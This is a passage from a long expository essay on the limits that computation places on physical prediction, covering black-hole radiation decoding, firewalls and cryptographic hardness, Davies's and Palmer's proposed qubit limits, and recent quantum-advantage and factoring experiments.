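Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, proved that the shortcut predicts no further ahead than calculating one step at a time. With either method, each decimal digit of starting data allows about 3.3 steps of prediction. The formula saves work, but multiplying by 2^n amplifies the error in the starting number just as taking the steps one by one does.

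We can also learn about the planets' past from the traces it left. Around 200 million years ago, lakes in what is now the eastern United States grew and shrank as changes in the Earth's orbit altered the climate, and they left layers of sediment. In 2019 Paul Olsen, Jacques Laskar and colleagues used these layers to measure a slow cycle that the orbits of Earth and Mars produce together. The cycle lasts 2.4 million years today and lasted about 1.75 million years then. They could not have calculated that earlier figure from the planets' present positions, because with today's data the errors grow too large within about 100 million years.

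## Decoding the radiation of a black hole

In 1976 Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole destroys the information about everything that falls into it. If he was right, the laws of physics cannot be run backwards, even in principle. Most physicists now think the information survives in the faint radiation a black hole gives off, but decoding it may take more computing than any observer could do.

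### How the information seemed to disappear

In quantum theory, fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the fluctuations on one side of any surface match those on the other. In a simplified picture of what Hawking calculated in 1974, one member of a matched pair of fluctuations escapes from a black hole's horizon while its partner stays inside. The escaping members look like heat radiation, and the hole slowly loses the energy they carry away.

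A black hole with the Sun's mass would have a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin. The cosmic microwave background is far warmer, so such a hole now absorbs more energy than it emits. If dark energy stays constant, the hole will start to shrink in roughly 300 billion years, and it will then take about 2 × 10^67 years to evaporate. Nobody has detected this radiation from a real black hole.

In Hawking's calculation, the radiation carries no details of what fell in. A black hole made from a star and one made from the same mass of encyclopaedias would emit the same radiation. Two different starting states would therefore have the same outcome, as when a computer erases a bit, except that no trace of the difference would remain anywhere, even in the surroundings. Quantum theory forbids this for an isolated system, but Hawking proposed that black holes are an exception.

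Most physicists, eventually including Hawking, came to blame his approximation, which applied quantum theory to the radiation but not to the curved space around it. Aaronson (2016), in *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations*, compares a black hole to a burning book. The smoke and ashes seem unrelated to the text, but someone who had all of the smoke and ashes and knew the laws of physics completely could in principle recover it.

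One reason for this change of view is a conjectured equivalence, called AdS/CFT, between gravity in a space with negative energy density and an ordinary quantum theory on that space's boundary. The boundary theory preserves information, so a black hole in that space should too. Our universe is not this kind of space, but many physicists expect the conclusion to carry over.

The information would stay hidden for a long time. Two qubits are fully entangled if each gives a random result when measured alone but the two results always match. Suppose a hole consists of 100 thoroughly scrambled qubits and emits them one at a time. By Don Page's formula, the entropy of the first 40 is within a millionth of a bit of the 40-bit maximum, so they reveal almost nothing. Once 60 are out, their entropy is only 40 bits, because they are partly entangled with one another. The radiation's entropy therefore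 rises until half the qubits are out, a moment called the Page time, and then falls to zero. In Hawking's calculation it never falls. *On the stabilizer complexity of Hawking radiation* (2025) explains that it keeps rising because every new particle leaves another entangled partner behind the horizon.

Since 2019 physicists have found ways to calculate the radiation's entropy that reproduce the rise and fall Page predicted. In these calculations, part of the interior of an old black hole, called an island, belongs to the same system as the radiation outside. *Algebraic Complexity and Black Hole Complementarity* (Corbeel, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general consensus that after the Page time an observer with enough of the radiation could in principle decode it. How the interior arises from the microscopic description remains unsettled.

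### A qubit with two partners

If the information comes out, a qubit that falls into a black hole seems to exist twice, once inside and once in the radiation, but quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state. In the 1990s Leonard Susskind, Gerard 't Hooft and others answered that the two apparent copies are one qubit described in two ways, and that no observer could see both. They called this idea complementarity.

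In 2012 Ahmed Almheiri, Donald Marolf, Joseph Polchinski and James Sully described an experiment in which one observer might see a contradiction. Alice collects the radiation of a black hole past its Page time and waits for the next qubit, B. If information comes out, B is entangled with the earlier radiation. If the horizon is smooth, as general relativity predicts, B is also entangled with a partner just inside. But a qubit that is fully entangled with one system cannot be correlated with any other. Alice could decode the early radiation, extract the qubit that matches B, check the match, then jump in and look for B's partner inside. They concluded that B is probably not entangled with a partner inside. In that case the horizon would be a wall of high-energy particles, called a firewall, that destroys anyone who falls in.

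### Harlow and Hayden's reply

Harlow and Hayden (2013), in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, argued that the hole would evaporate before Alice finished decoding. They conjectured that decoding takes time exponential in the hole's entropy. The entropy grows as the square of the hole's mass and the lifetime as the cube, so a hole with n qubits of entropy lasts for a time proportional to n^(3/2).

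Their estimate comes from counting. Suppose r qubits have come out and h remain in the hole. The radiation can be in any of about 2^h states, depending on what is left inside, and Alice's computer has to turn each one into a readable form. Describing one of those states takes about 2^r numbers. With nothing to simplify the task, the number of quantum gates she needs is therefore roughly

2^h × 2^r = 2^(h + r)

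A black hole with the Sun's mass has a horizon radius of 3 kilometres and an entropy of about 10^77 in units of Boltzmann's constant, or 1.5 × 10^77 bits. The sum h + r roughly equals this original entropy. Aaronson gives the decoding time as about 2^(10^67) years, but an exponent matching the entropy is ten billion times larger.

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| The universe's budget so far | 10^120, or 2^399 |
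| The budget when the hole has evaporated, if it keeps growing as the square of the universe's age | 2 × 10^234, or 2^778 |
| Decoding by Harlow and Hayden's estimate | 2^(1.5 × 10^77) |

The storage needed is modest by comparison, since the universe's 10^90 bits of memory could hold the contents of 10^13 such holes. Even an observer with perfect data would lack the computing capacity to decode the radiation, whereas for the litre of air the limit on data was reached long before the limit on computing.

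Undoing the scrambling is much harder than the scrambling itself. Lloyd's speed limit allows the hole at most about 5 × 10^155 operations, or 2^517, in its whole life. If Alice had every qubit, she could run the same steps backwards, as Google's researchers did on their chip. But she cannot apply the reversed steps without the h qubits still inside the hole, which she cannot reach.

This obstacle disappears once the hole has evaporated. Harlow and Hayden expect that an observer who stayed outside and caught all the radiation undisturbed could check, in a time that grows as a power of the entropy, that no information was lost. Reversing all 5 × 10^155 operations would still take more operations than the universe could have performed so far. The observer would have to catch the radiation close to the hole, because it would otherwise spread over 10^67 light years, far past the event horizon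 that constant dark energy creates.

### Why decoding might have no shortcut

A counting argument cannot prove that decoding is hard, as protein folding showed. Most possible operations on n qubits need exponentially many gates, but a black hole scrambles its contents with far fewer. Its operation is therefore not typical, and there might be a shortcut for decoding.

Harlow and Hayden gave evidence against a shortcut by proving that a fast method for decoding every possible black hole would let quantum computers quickly solve every problem in a class called SZK. One of these problems is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Computer scientists doubt that quantum computers can solve the whole class quickly, but nobody has proved that they can't.

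Aaronson replaced this assumption with a more familiar one from cryptography, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but no efficient method can find x from f(x). He needs one that gives a different output for every input and that even quantum computers can't invert efficiently, so multiplying two primes doesn't qualify.

He then described a state that a black hole might be in. The hole holds a random string x, and the radiation is in a superposition of two versions, x followed by a 0 and f(x) followed by a 1. B always has the same value as that last qubit. B and the last qubit would be fully entangled if the rest of the radiation were the same in both versions, but the difference destroys the entanglement, as a measurement would. To restore it, Alice has to make the rest of the radiation identical in both versions, and Aaronson proved that any method of doing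 so perfectly could also be used to invert f. Processes that compute such functions are therefore effectively irreversible for an observer who sees only the output, however accurate the data.

These proofs concern specially designed states. *Rescuing Complementarity With Little Drama* (2016) points out that someone might set up a black hole whose radiation is easy to decode. Aaronson expects the radiation of ordinary black holes, which scramble information thoroughly, to be at least as hard to decode as his examples, but he has no proof.

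Cochran and Mantri (2026), in *Black Hole Radiation Decoding in the Haar Random Oracle Model*, come closer to the ordinary case by treating the hole's scrambling as a black box. Their decoder can run the scrambling forwards and backwards on its own qubits, with unlimited computing between runs, but cannot see how it works. They proved that, for scrambling chosen at random, recovering one qubit noticeably better than by guessing takes about 2^h uses of the box, provided that at most a sixteenth of the qubits remain in the hole. An existing method needs no more uses than that.

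A hole of the Sun's mass reaches this stage when about 3 × 10^65 years of its life are left. It still has 9 × 10^75 qubits, so decoding would take about 2^(9 × 10^75) uses. The number of uses drops below the universe's budget only when fewer than 400 qubits remain. The hole would then weigh a tenth of a milligram, about five times the Planck mass (the scale at which quantum gravity dominates), and would have about 10^-37 seconds left. Like Zalka's proof about Grover's search, the result does not rule out a shortcut that uses the details of the scrambling.

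### Cryptography from black holes

Brakerski (2022) proved in *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* that black-hole radiation can be hard to decode if and only if EFI pairs exist. An EFI pair is two kinds of quantum state that a computer can prepare quickly and that differ greatly, but that no efficient test can tell apart. Many quantum protocols for secure communication also exist if and only if EFI pairs do.

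One half of the proof constructs hard-to-decode radiation from an EFI pair. It starts with a fully entangled pair of qubits and scrambles one of them in one of four ways, chosen by two random bits. The radiation contains the scrambled qubit and the two bits, which are encrypted using the EFI pair. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and restore the entanglement, but an efficient observer would find no correlation with the other qubit. In the examples given by Harlow and Hayden and by Aaronson, some correlation was easy to find, and even a weak one might let Alice detect a contradiction by repeating the experiment. The other half of the proof constructs an EFI pair from any hard-to-decode radiation.

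### Whether the assumptions still stand

By late 2026, nobody had proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they can, they can also quickly invert any function that is easy to compute. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's assault on the impossible* on 28 November that the P versus NP question was still open amid rumours about unpublished AI results, and that an AI proof of P = NP would endanger the encryption of everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets.

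The year's attacks on individual ciphers matter less here, because Aaronson's argument holds as long as one function survives. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't help Alice either, because the new algorithm saves time only on formulas vastly larger than one that tracked every operation of a Sun-mass black hole.

If P did equal NP, Aaronson's special holes would become easy to decode, because inverting f is the only hard step, but ordinary holes might still be hard. He knows of no problem with classical inputs and outputs whose solution would make decoding easy in general, even if computers could quickly solve every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory. Brakerski cites William Kretschmer's result that EFI pairs can exist in an idealised world where quantum computers quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can check. There could therefore still be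 reason to think decoding is hard even if ordinary cryptography were broken. Cochran and Mantri still treated the original assumption about SZK as unproven in October 2026.

### The shape of the interior

In 2019 Adam Brown, Hrant Gharibyan, Geoffrey Penington and Leonard Susskind proposed in *The Python's Lunch* (2019) that the difficulty of decoding has a geometric meaning. The interior of an old black hole can be narrow, widen into a bulge and narrow again, like a snake that has swallowed an animal. If S_bulge is the entropy associated with the widest surface and S_neck that of the narrow one nearest the outside, they conjectured that recovering what lies beyond the neck takes a time of roughly

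e^((S_bulge − S_neck)/2)

The idea comes from simplified models in which a circuit turns the interior into the radiation and m of the circuit's output qubits must all be 0. Running the circuit produces that outcome about once in 2^m attempts. A relative of Grover's search reduces this to about 2^(m/2) steps, which explains the factor of one half in the exponent.

Waddell and Xu (2026), in *Black holes as black boxes*, proved that no method can do better if the circuit is a random black box. Recovering a single bit correctly two thirds of the time takes at least 2^(m/2)/51 uses of the circuit. For m = 800 qubits, that is 5 × 10^118 uses, close to the universe's total computational capacity, and a large black hole would require vastly more.

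Stabilizer circuits, however, a restricted family that ordinary computers can simulate, always have a fast decoder if they preserve the information. Several models built from them reproduce important features of AdS/CFT, so sharing those features with gravity does not make decoding hard. Waddell and Xu do not know how to prove that decoding is hard in more realistic models.

Corbeel and colleagues study the interior using the algebra of the measurements observers can make. In one description, information that fell in travels through the interior, while in the other, the outgoing radiation contains it in a complicated form. For the simplest cases, they found that a generalised Fourier transform converts one description into the other, and that this takes a lot of computation. They caution that the algebra does not guarantee that a matching spacetime exists.

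Joshi and Mishra (2026) prove in *Black-Hole Microstate Hair Requires a Horizon Measurement* that if the horizon is perfectly smooth for someone falling in, no outside procedure, however long it runs, can detect differences between the hole's internal states. If the horizon departs from smoothness by a small amount ε, such a procedure can tell two states apart by at most 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 0.2 for ε = 0.01. This limits what can be detected from outside at all, so it would hold even if decoding were easy.

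### Ways around the deadline

Oppenheim and Unruh (2014), in *Firewalls and flat mirrors*, proposed that Alice could decode before the hole exists. She prepares two fully entangled quantum memories and performs the decoding operation on the first, however long it takes. She then transfers the contents of the second to ordinary matter and collapses it into a black hole. When the hole emits B, the matching qubit is already in the first memory. To make such a hole, she would lower boxes of heat radiation towards a small black hole, feeding it faster than it evaporates.

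Aaronson accepts that Harlow and Hayden's argument fails for a hole made this way, but he thinks it would still be an important result if it covered every natural hole and every hole that an efficient computation could produce. The precomputation must also fit within the universe's limit on operations. Oppenheim and Unruh expect the operation on the memory to be easier than decoding radiation, but if it is still exponential in the entropy, the limit would rule it out for any hole much heavier than a tenth of a milligram.

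John Preskill asked whether Alice could instead keep the hole from evaporating by feeding it matter. A Sun-mass hole radiates only 9 × 10^-29 watts, so all the matter now inside the particle horizon could sustain it for about 10^91 years, but she would need about 2^(10^77) years to decode the radiation.

Relativity could give her computer extra time. Harlow and Hayden examined a hole at the bottom of a long throat in space, where clocks run more slowly than those of a computer outside. In their example, sending the answer back down the throat took longer than the hole would take to return by chance to nearly the same state as before. In a universe with constant dark energy, the formulas in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* would limit an observer's speedup to a factor of about 10^32 at the temperatures considered earlier, which hardly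 changes an exponent of 10^77.

Another objection involves a quantum computer that simulates a universe containing a black hole. Its operator could pause the simulation, decode the radiation and then let the simulated Alice jump in. Harlow and Hayden answered that the laws of physics have to be consistent for observers inside the universe, and that interference from outside might itself wreck the black hole's interior.

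### Whether difficulty can remove a contradiction

Oppenheim and Unruh argue that the contradiction matters even if Alice never does the experiment. If B really were fully entangled with two systems, the mathematical object that describes their joint state would not be a valid quantum state, because some of the quantities that should be probabilities would be negative.

Harlow and Hayden reply that no single description has to contain both of B's partners. The older idea of complementarity had already dropped the assumption that two things are separate if no observer could reach both. Harlow and Hayden extend this to things that no observer has the time or memory to measure. Either Alice's description leaves out B's partner in the early radiation, or that partner is the same qubit as the one inside the horizon.

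On this view, the contradiction arises from an approximation, the combined use of general relativity and quantum field theory. Physicists already expect this approximation to fail at enormous energies. Aaronson explains that Harlow and Hayden add a second case, in which it fails at ordinary energies when someone carries out an exponentially hard computation. A full theory of quantum gravity would then be needed to determine what Alice experiences, and she might find a firewall that her own computation created. Susskind (2014), in *Computational Complexity and Black Hole Horizons*, likewise concluded that creating a firewall is possible but probably too hard for a hole that forms in a sudden collapse and then evaporates. If someone trapped the radiation around the hole for an exponentially long time, firewalls might become common.

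The laws governing the gas and the three black holes are consistent whatever anyone can compute. Here, the limit on what observers can compute acts partly as a law, because it determines where the ordinary description of space stops applying. It therefore needs stronger justification. A fast decoder would bring back the original paradox for Alice, and a different experiment might create a paradox that observers could find without any computation.

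Harlow made the second point himself in *Jerusalem Lectures on Black Holes and Quantum Information* (2014). He added that the difficulty of decoding does not answer some arguments for firewalls, because they rely on what a typical state of a black hole looks like and involve no experiment. A physicist in the 1920s could have insisted that a particle has an exact position and an exact speed, and that nobody had yet learned to measure them together. Quantum mechanics met that objection by replacing the classical description, but no comparable theory of a black hole's interior exists yet.

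Brakerski reverses the reasoning. If computational difficulty always prevents Alice's experiment, then hard problems of the kind cryptography needs must exist. His conclusion assumes that evaporation preserves information, that known physics holds near the horizon, that a model made of qubits captures the task, and that there is at least one black hole whose radiation no efficient decoder can decode. Someone who believes in firewalls can reject the assumption about the horizon, and black holes would then give them no reason to think that any cipher is safe.

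## An entangled state of 400 particles

Decoding the radiation of a Sun-mass black hole would mean controlling about 10^77 entangled qubits. But writing down the joint state of just a few hundred qubits can take more numbers than the universe could store. Davies argued in 2007 that quantum theory may fail at that point. In *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, Palmer (2026) proposes a replacement for quantum theory in which large quantum computers would lose their advantage over ordinary ones.

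### Why each qubit doubles the list

A qubit in a superposition has two amplitudes, one for the result 0 and one for the result 1. Each amplitude has a size, whose square is the probability of that result, and a phase, an angle that determines whether it reinforces or cancels other amplitudes. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for the results 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the qubits are independent, each of the four is the product of one amplitude from each qubit, so 2n amplitudes are enough to describe n independent qubits.

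Entangled qubits have no separate descriptions of this kind. For example, two qubits can have amplitudes of 1/√2 for 00 and 11 and zero for 01 and 10. If the qubits were independent, the product of the amplitudes for 00 and 11 would equal the product of those for 01 and 10, because both products would contain the same four factors. Here the first product is 1/2 and the second is 0, so the qubits are entangled.

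Describing a general state of n qubits takes a list of 2^n amplitudes, so each extra qubit doubles the list. At eight bytes per amplitude, the list for 50 qubits fills 9 petabytes, roughly the memory of one of the largest supercomputers. The list for 300 qubits has more entries than the 10^90 bits that the matter in the observable universe could store. The list for 400 qubits has 2.6 × 10^120 entries.

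### Davies's limit and his exception

Davies compared the length of this list with the universe's limit, which is about 10^122 bits, or 2^405, if gravity stores information. Specifying a general entangled state of more than about 400 particles would take more bits than that. He asked whether this marks a fundamental physical limit and answered, "It seems to me that it must." He relied on Landauer's view of physics, as in his argument about proteins. The threshold would rise by two particles each time the universe doubled in age.

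Davies recognised that counting amplitudes is too crude, because the number of nonzero amplitudes depends on the measurement used to describe the state. If 400 photons are all polarised at 45 degrees, all 2^400 amplitudes are equal when one describes the photons as horizontal or vertical, but only one is nonzero when one describes them along their own direction. A short program can also generate a long list of amplitudes, just as one can generate the digits of π. Davies therefore proposed applying the limit to the length of the shortest program that could generate the amplitudes.

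Nearly all possible states of 500 qubits exceed that limit, but those used in Shor's factoring algorithm do not. The algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, puts the qubits into a superposition of many inputs to a repeating function and uses interference to find how often the function repeats. An ordinary computer can work out the factors from that. The starting state and every step have short descriptions, so Davies expected machines to be able to prepare these states.

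He still thought that a computer with 500 entangled qubits might fail later in its run. Random errors would make the amplitudes harder to compress, until describing them took more information than the universe could hold. The ordinary laws might then break down, causing additional errors that no correction scheme could remove.

This seems to overestimate how quickly the description grows. A machine's state follows from its starting state and the list of gates it has applied. Recording each gate, including which qubits it acts on and by what angle, takes about 50 bits, so a billion gates on 500 qubits take about 6 gigabytes to describe. Each random error adds a short entry recording what happened, where and when. The description would exceed 10^122 bits only after about 2 × 10^120 gates or errors, which is about as many operations as the whole universe could have performed. Davies's exception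 therefore covers every state that anyone could build from a simple starting state.

### Coins that need 2^400 numbers

The probabilities of 400 coin tosses also form a list of 2^400 numbers, one for each sequence of heads and tails. A short rule generates the list if the coins are fair and independent. There may be no short rule if the coins influence one another in arbitrary ways, but even then nobody concludes that the universe has to store the list.

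The limit on the universe's memory also counts only states that a measurement could tell apart, not amplitudes. By that measure, 400 qubits use only 400 of the available 10^122 bits. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved a matching limit on communication. Someone who measures n qubits cannot reliably read more than n bits from them, however the sender prepared them. *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (2010) notes that this rules out storing 2^n ordinary bits in n qubits, even though describing the qubits seems to take that many numbers.

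Davies could reply that the amplitudes affect what happens and so must exist in some form, even if nobody can read them. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich held a related view, that quantum computers were impossible in principle because maintaining such long lists should use up resources. Aaronson defended the long lists in *Are Quantum States Exponentially Long Vectors?*, a 2005 reply to Goldreich, and argued that they are less extravagant than they look.

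His defence was that existing experiments are hard to explain without them. Anyone who thinks quantum computers are impossible needs to name a property that separates the states laboratories have already made from those used in Shor's algorithm. Tiny amplitudes can't be that property, because a thousand photons polarised at 45 degrees have amplitudes of about 3 × 10^-151 and are easy to make.

Aaronson tried to draw a better dividing line, between states that a reasonably short formula can describe using only sums and products of single-qubit states and states that need longer formulas. He proved that quantum computers can make states whose shortest such formula grows faster than any fixed power of n. Shor's algorithm also produces such states if a conjecture about the multiples of large primes is true. But he knew of no reason why all states in nature should have short formulas, and he suspected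 that magnetic crystals might already contain states that need enormous ones.

He compared quantum theory with probability theory to show that the lists are not so extravagant. Both describe n objects with a list of numbers whose length grows exponentially with n, and in both the list changes at once when someone learns a result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative and so can cancel.

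A computer can imitate 400 interacting coins by tossing simulated coins one after another and following only the resulting sequence. No similar shortcut is known for general quantum states, because contributions from the sequences the computer ignored might have cancelled the one it followed. Aaronson also proved that a classical description whose length grows only as a power of n can replace a quantum state for answering a wide range of questions, but using it may take exponentially more computing, so the difficulty is more in the number of operations than in the memory.

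### Palmer's grainy quantum theory

Palmer's theory, which he calls Rational Quantum Mechanics, keeps the Schrödinger equation, the rule for how quantum states change over time, but allows a state to be described only in terms of certain measurements. For those measurements, the probability of each result must be a fraction m/L, where m and L are whole numbers and L is enormous, and the phase must be a whole-number multiple of 1/L of a full turn. Ordinary quantum theory corresponds to an infinite L.

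A qubit is then a string of L bits. The share of 1s gives the probability of the result 1, and moving the bits around in a cycle changes the phase. N entangled qubits are N such strings, which hold N × L bits in total. In ordinary quantum theory, a general state of N qubits takes 2^(N+1) − 2 numbers. Each amplitude needs two, less one because the probabilities add up to 1 and another because shifting every phase equally changes nothing. The strings can't supply even one bit for each of these numbers when

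2^(N+1) − 2 > N × L

With L = 16, five qubits have 80 bits for the 62 numbers that describe their state, but six have only 96 bits for 126 numbers. For very large L, the limit is roughly log2 L qubits.

Palmer was looking for a theory that makes sense of quantum measurement. *Solving the Mysteries of Quantum Mechanics* (Palmer, 2026) uses a theorem by Ivan Niven to explain why some pairs of measurements exclude each other. By this theorem, an angle that is a rational fraction of a full turn has a rational cosine only if it is a multiple of 60 or 90 degrees. For a photon passing through an interferometer, one measurement requires the angle to be a rational fraction of a full turn, and the other requires its cosine to be rational. Except at a few special angles, the state is defined for only one of them.

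To estimate L, Palmer assumes that the graininess comes from gravity. Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose had proposed that an object in a superposition of two places settles into one of them after a time of about ħ/E_G, where E_G is the energy needed to pull its two copies apart against their gravity. Palmer supposes that a collapsing string loses one bit per Planck time. Setting the two times equal gives

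L = E_P/E_G

where E_P, the Planck energy, is about 2 × 10^9 joules.

| Qubit | Palmer's estimate of L | log2 L |
|---|---|---|
| Electron in a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor trap | 10^64 to 10^70 | 212 to 232 |
| Infrared photon | 10^91 | 302 |
| Trapped ion | 10^109 | 362 |
| Photon with a wavelength of 10^25 metres, in two places one Planck length apart | 10^298 | 990 |

Palmer rounds these limits to 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 qubits, and argues that no technology could ever exceed 1,000. He thinks his ion figure is too close to Davies's 400 to be a coincidence. The match is loose, since his estimates range from 212 to 990 and he rounded 362 up to 400. His ion figure also assumes an energy gap of 10^-9 electronvolts between 0 and 1. The gap is about 3 × 10^-5 electronvolts in the barium ions of Quantinuum's quantum computer Helios, and with that value his formula gives roughly 330 qubits.

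The gravitational formula comes from the Diósi-Penrose proposal. Ivezic (2026), in *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn't*, points out that an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy ruled out the simplest version of that proposal in 2021, because a germanium crystal did not give off the faint radiation that collapse should cause. Palmer's theory predicts no such radiation, so the experiment doesn't refute it. But Palmer uses the proposal's collapse time without the mechanism that made the proposal testable.

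Palmer's theory also counts the numbers a general state would need, even when the actual state has a short recipe. Davies rejected that assumption and thought Shor's algorithm could escape his limit because its states have short recipes. Palmer expects the algorithm to fail, but he offers no experiment in which a state with a short recipe has run out of bits.

### The proposed test

The algorithm is a good test because anyone can check its answer by multiplying the factors. Palmer cites a circuit that uses N perfect qubits to factor a number of N − 1 bits, so factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 2,049 qubits, twice his highest limit. He predicts that no quantum computer will ever factor a number that size unless an ordinary computer can.

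The failure would be gradual. Five qubits below the limit, the strings can supply 32 bits for each number in the general state, and one qubit below it they can supply only two. On a machine shielded from all other disturbances, the results should become noisier as the number of qubits approaches the limit. Palmer thinks researchers could look for this within five years if the quantum industry keeps to its plans.

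The limit applies to perfect qubits. In practice these are logical qubits, each encoded in several physical qubits so that a computer can detect and correct errors. *Rational quantum mechanics*, the University of Oxford's March 2026 announcement of the paper's publication, says the failure starts at a few hundred error-corrected qubits. Ivezic argues that Palmer doesn't fully explain how the limit applies to an error-corrected machine, whose physical qubits are also entangled with one another.

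In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson welcomed the clear prediction and hoped its supporters would not "move the goalposts" if it failed. He would find it "shocking and revolutionary" if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible.

### Random circuits

The experiments that come closest to using the full list of amplitudes are called random circuit sampling. A quantum computer applies randomly chosen gates to all its qubits for many cycles and then measures them, which gives a string of 0s and 1s. Interference makes some strings more likely than others. Researchers repeat the run, usually about a million times, and score the strings as

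2^n × (average ideal probability of the strings obtained) − 1

A perfect machine scores about 1 because it produces likely strings more often, and a machine that prints random bits scores 0. An ordinary computer has to simulate the circuit to calculate the ideal probabilities.

In 2019 Google used 53 qubits to produce a million strings in about 200 seconds. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports an estimate from the time that a classical system with a million processor cores would need 10,000 years to do the same. Better classical methods have since reduced the computation required by orders of magnitude, while the quantum experiments have grown.

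Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, used 78 qubits of a commercial IBM chip for 40 cycles. The chip produced a million strings in 22 seconds. The team estimates that the supercomputer Frontier would need 2.7 million years with the usual method, or 1,200 years if it had enough memory to hold all 3 × 10^23 amplitudes. Noise reduced the fidelity to 1.8 × 10^-4, meaning that roughly one string in 5,600 carried the ideal signal.

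Sedrakyan and colleagues could not score the full circuit directly, because computing even one ideal probability would take Frontier about 1,500 years at the efficiency they assume. They instead estimated the fidelity both by cutting the circuit into pieces small enough for a computer to simulate and by running a circuit forwards and then backwards, as in the Willow echo experiment. The two estimates agreed, and the fidelity fell by about 18 per cent per cycle throughout, as expected from steady hardware noise.

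Quantinuum has run random circuits on all 98 qubits of Helios. Aaronson considers deep circuits of about 100 qubits hopeless to simulate with any current classical method, and notes that Quantinuum's low error rates kept its score close to that of a perfect machine. He sees verification as the main weakness. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) notes that if no classical computer can simulate a circuit, none can check its output either.

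*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects that an earlier 56-qubit Quantinuum experiment took only 20 to 100 strings from each circuit, too few to test the distribution. The philosopher Amit Hagar argues that classical computers have caught up with nearly every claimed quantum advantage within eighteen months. Researchers have also designed circuits whose quality they can certify without a full simulation, but the structure that allows this can also help classical computers simulate them. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) reports simulating one such experiment, but found that its method appears unable to simulate a newer IBM circuit.

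The results are strong evidence that quantum theory still holds for a state of 98 qubits, which can spread over some 3 × 10^29 amplitudes. They don't test Palmer's theory, whose lowest limit is about 200 qubits.

### Large entangled states and logical qubits

The number of entangled qubits is a poor guide to how much of the list a state uses. In October 2025, *Big cats* (2025) reported entangling 120 superconducting qubits in a GHZ state, 45 more than the previous record for such a state. In a GHZ state, named after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger, the qubits are in a superposition of all 0s and all 1s, so only two of the 2^120 amplitudes here are nonzero. A superconductor contains far more than 120 electrons, but Palmer notes that they move as a single collective state that uses a tiny part of the list.

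Logical qubits are more relevant. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reported in December that a quantum computer had used 70 error-corrected logical qubits for a calculation that would take ordinary supercomputers years. In September the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but its code could detect errors but not correct them, according to *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026). In another trial, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase encoded 12 logical qubits in 97 physical ones, but they did not establish protection against errors for the whole computation, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026).

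Error rates are falling as well. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported a logical failure rate of one in 200,000 on Helios.

### How many qubits factoring takes

According to Physics World, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA number fell from tens of millions several years ago to a million in 2025 and 100,000 by February 2026. The company Oratomic has since lowered the estimate to 10,000. Nobody has built a machine that could carry out any of these designs.

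Palmer's limit concerns the number of logical qubits, which has fallen more slowly. Craig Gidney's 2025 design used about 1,399, well below the 2,049 in Palmer's example but still above his highest limit of 1,000. Ivezic points out that a further 30 per cent cut would bring the number below that limit.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, is closer to that limit. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, explains that the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length, and elliptic-curve keys typically have 256 bits instead of 2,048. Ivezic reports estimates that breaking one would take about 1,100 to 1,200 logical qubits. An absolute limit of 1,000 would therefore offer little assurance that common encryption is safe, although a limit of 200 to 400 would rule out all these designs.

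### What would refute Palmer

If a quantum computer factored a 2048-bit RSA number with Shor's algorithm, Palmer's central prediction would be wrong. If the computer used a design like Gidney's, the result would also show that more than 1,000 logical qubits can work as ordinary quantum theory predicts.

A smaller machine could refute Palmer's estimates for present technologies. If a trapped-ion computer ran his circuit with 500 logical qubits and factored 499-bit numbers as often as ordinary quantum theory predicts, the result would show that the algorithm still works at well over 400 qubits. It would not demonstrate a quantum advantage, because classical computers can factor numbers of that size. Palmer could still maintain his limit of 1,000 qubits. If better algorithms let a machine factor a 2048-bit number with 900 logical qubits, his prediction about RSA would be wrong, but that limit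 would not be refuted.

A GHZ state of 10,000 qubits would not refute him, nor would a chip with a million physical qubits that encoded only 100 logical ones. Random circuits on more than 400 logical qubits would use nearly all the amplitudes, but researchers would need a convincing way to check the output. They might be able to check it by running the circuit forwards and then backwards, if Palmer's theory predicted how the qubits should fail to return to their starting state.

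A failure to factor large numbers would be hard to interpret, because noise could also cause it. Hagar accepts quantum theory and questions only whether the noise in large machines behaves as error correction requires, and the mathematician Gil Kalai also expects noise to be an obstacle. The failures would support Palmer only if they began near his predicted number of logical qubits and persisted when engineers reduced every known source of noise.

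### Simulating 400 qubits

If ordinary quantum theory is right, some observers inside the universe can predict the behaviour of 400 entangled qubits, while others would need more computation than the universe allows. A classical computer could not store every amplitude, even if it used all the matter in the observable universe. It can save memory by adding up the contributions of sequences of intermediate results one at a time, but the number of sequences doubles with every gate that creates a new superposition. A circuit with 1,000 such gates would have 2^1000 sequences, far more than the 2^399 operations the universe allows.

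Classical shortcuts exist for GHZ states, circuits with little entanglement and some noisy circuits. No known shortcut works for every deep circuit. Aaronson is confident in the quantum advantage but allows for a breakthrough in classical algorithms.

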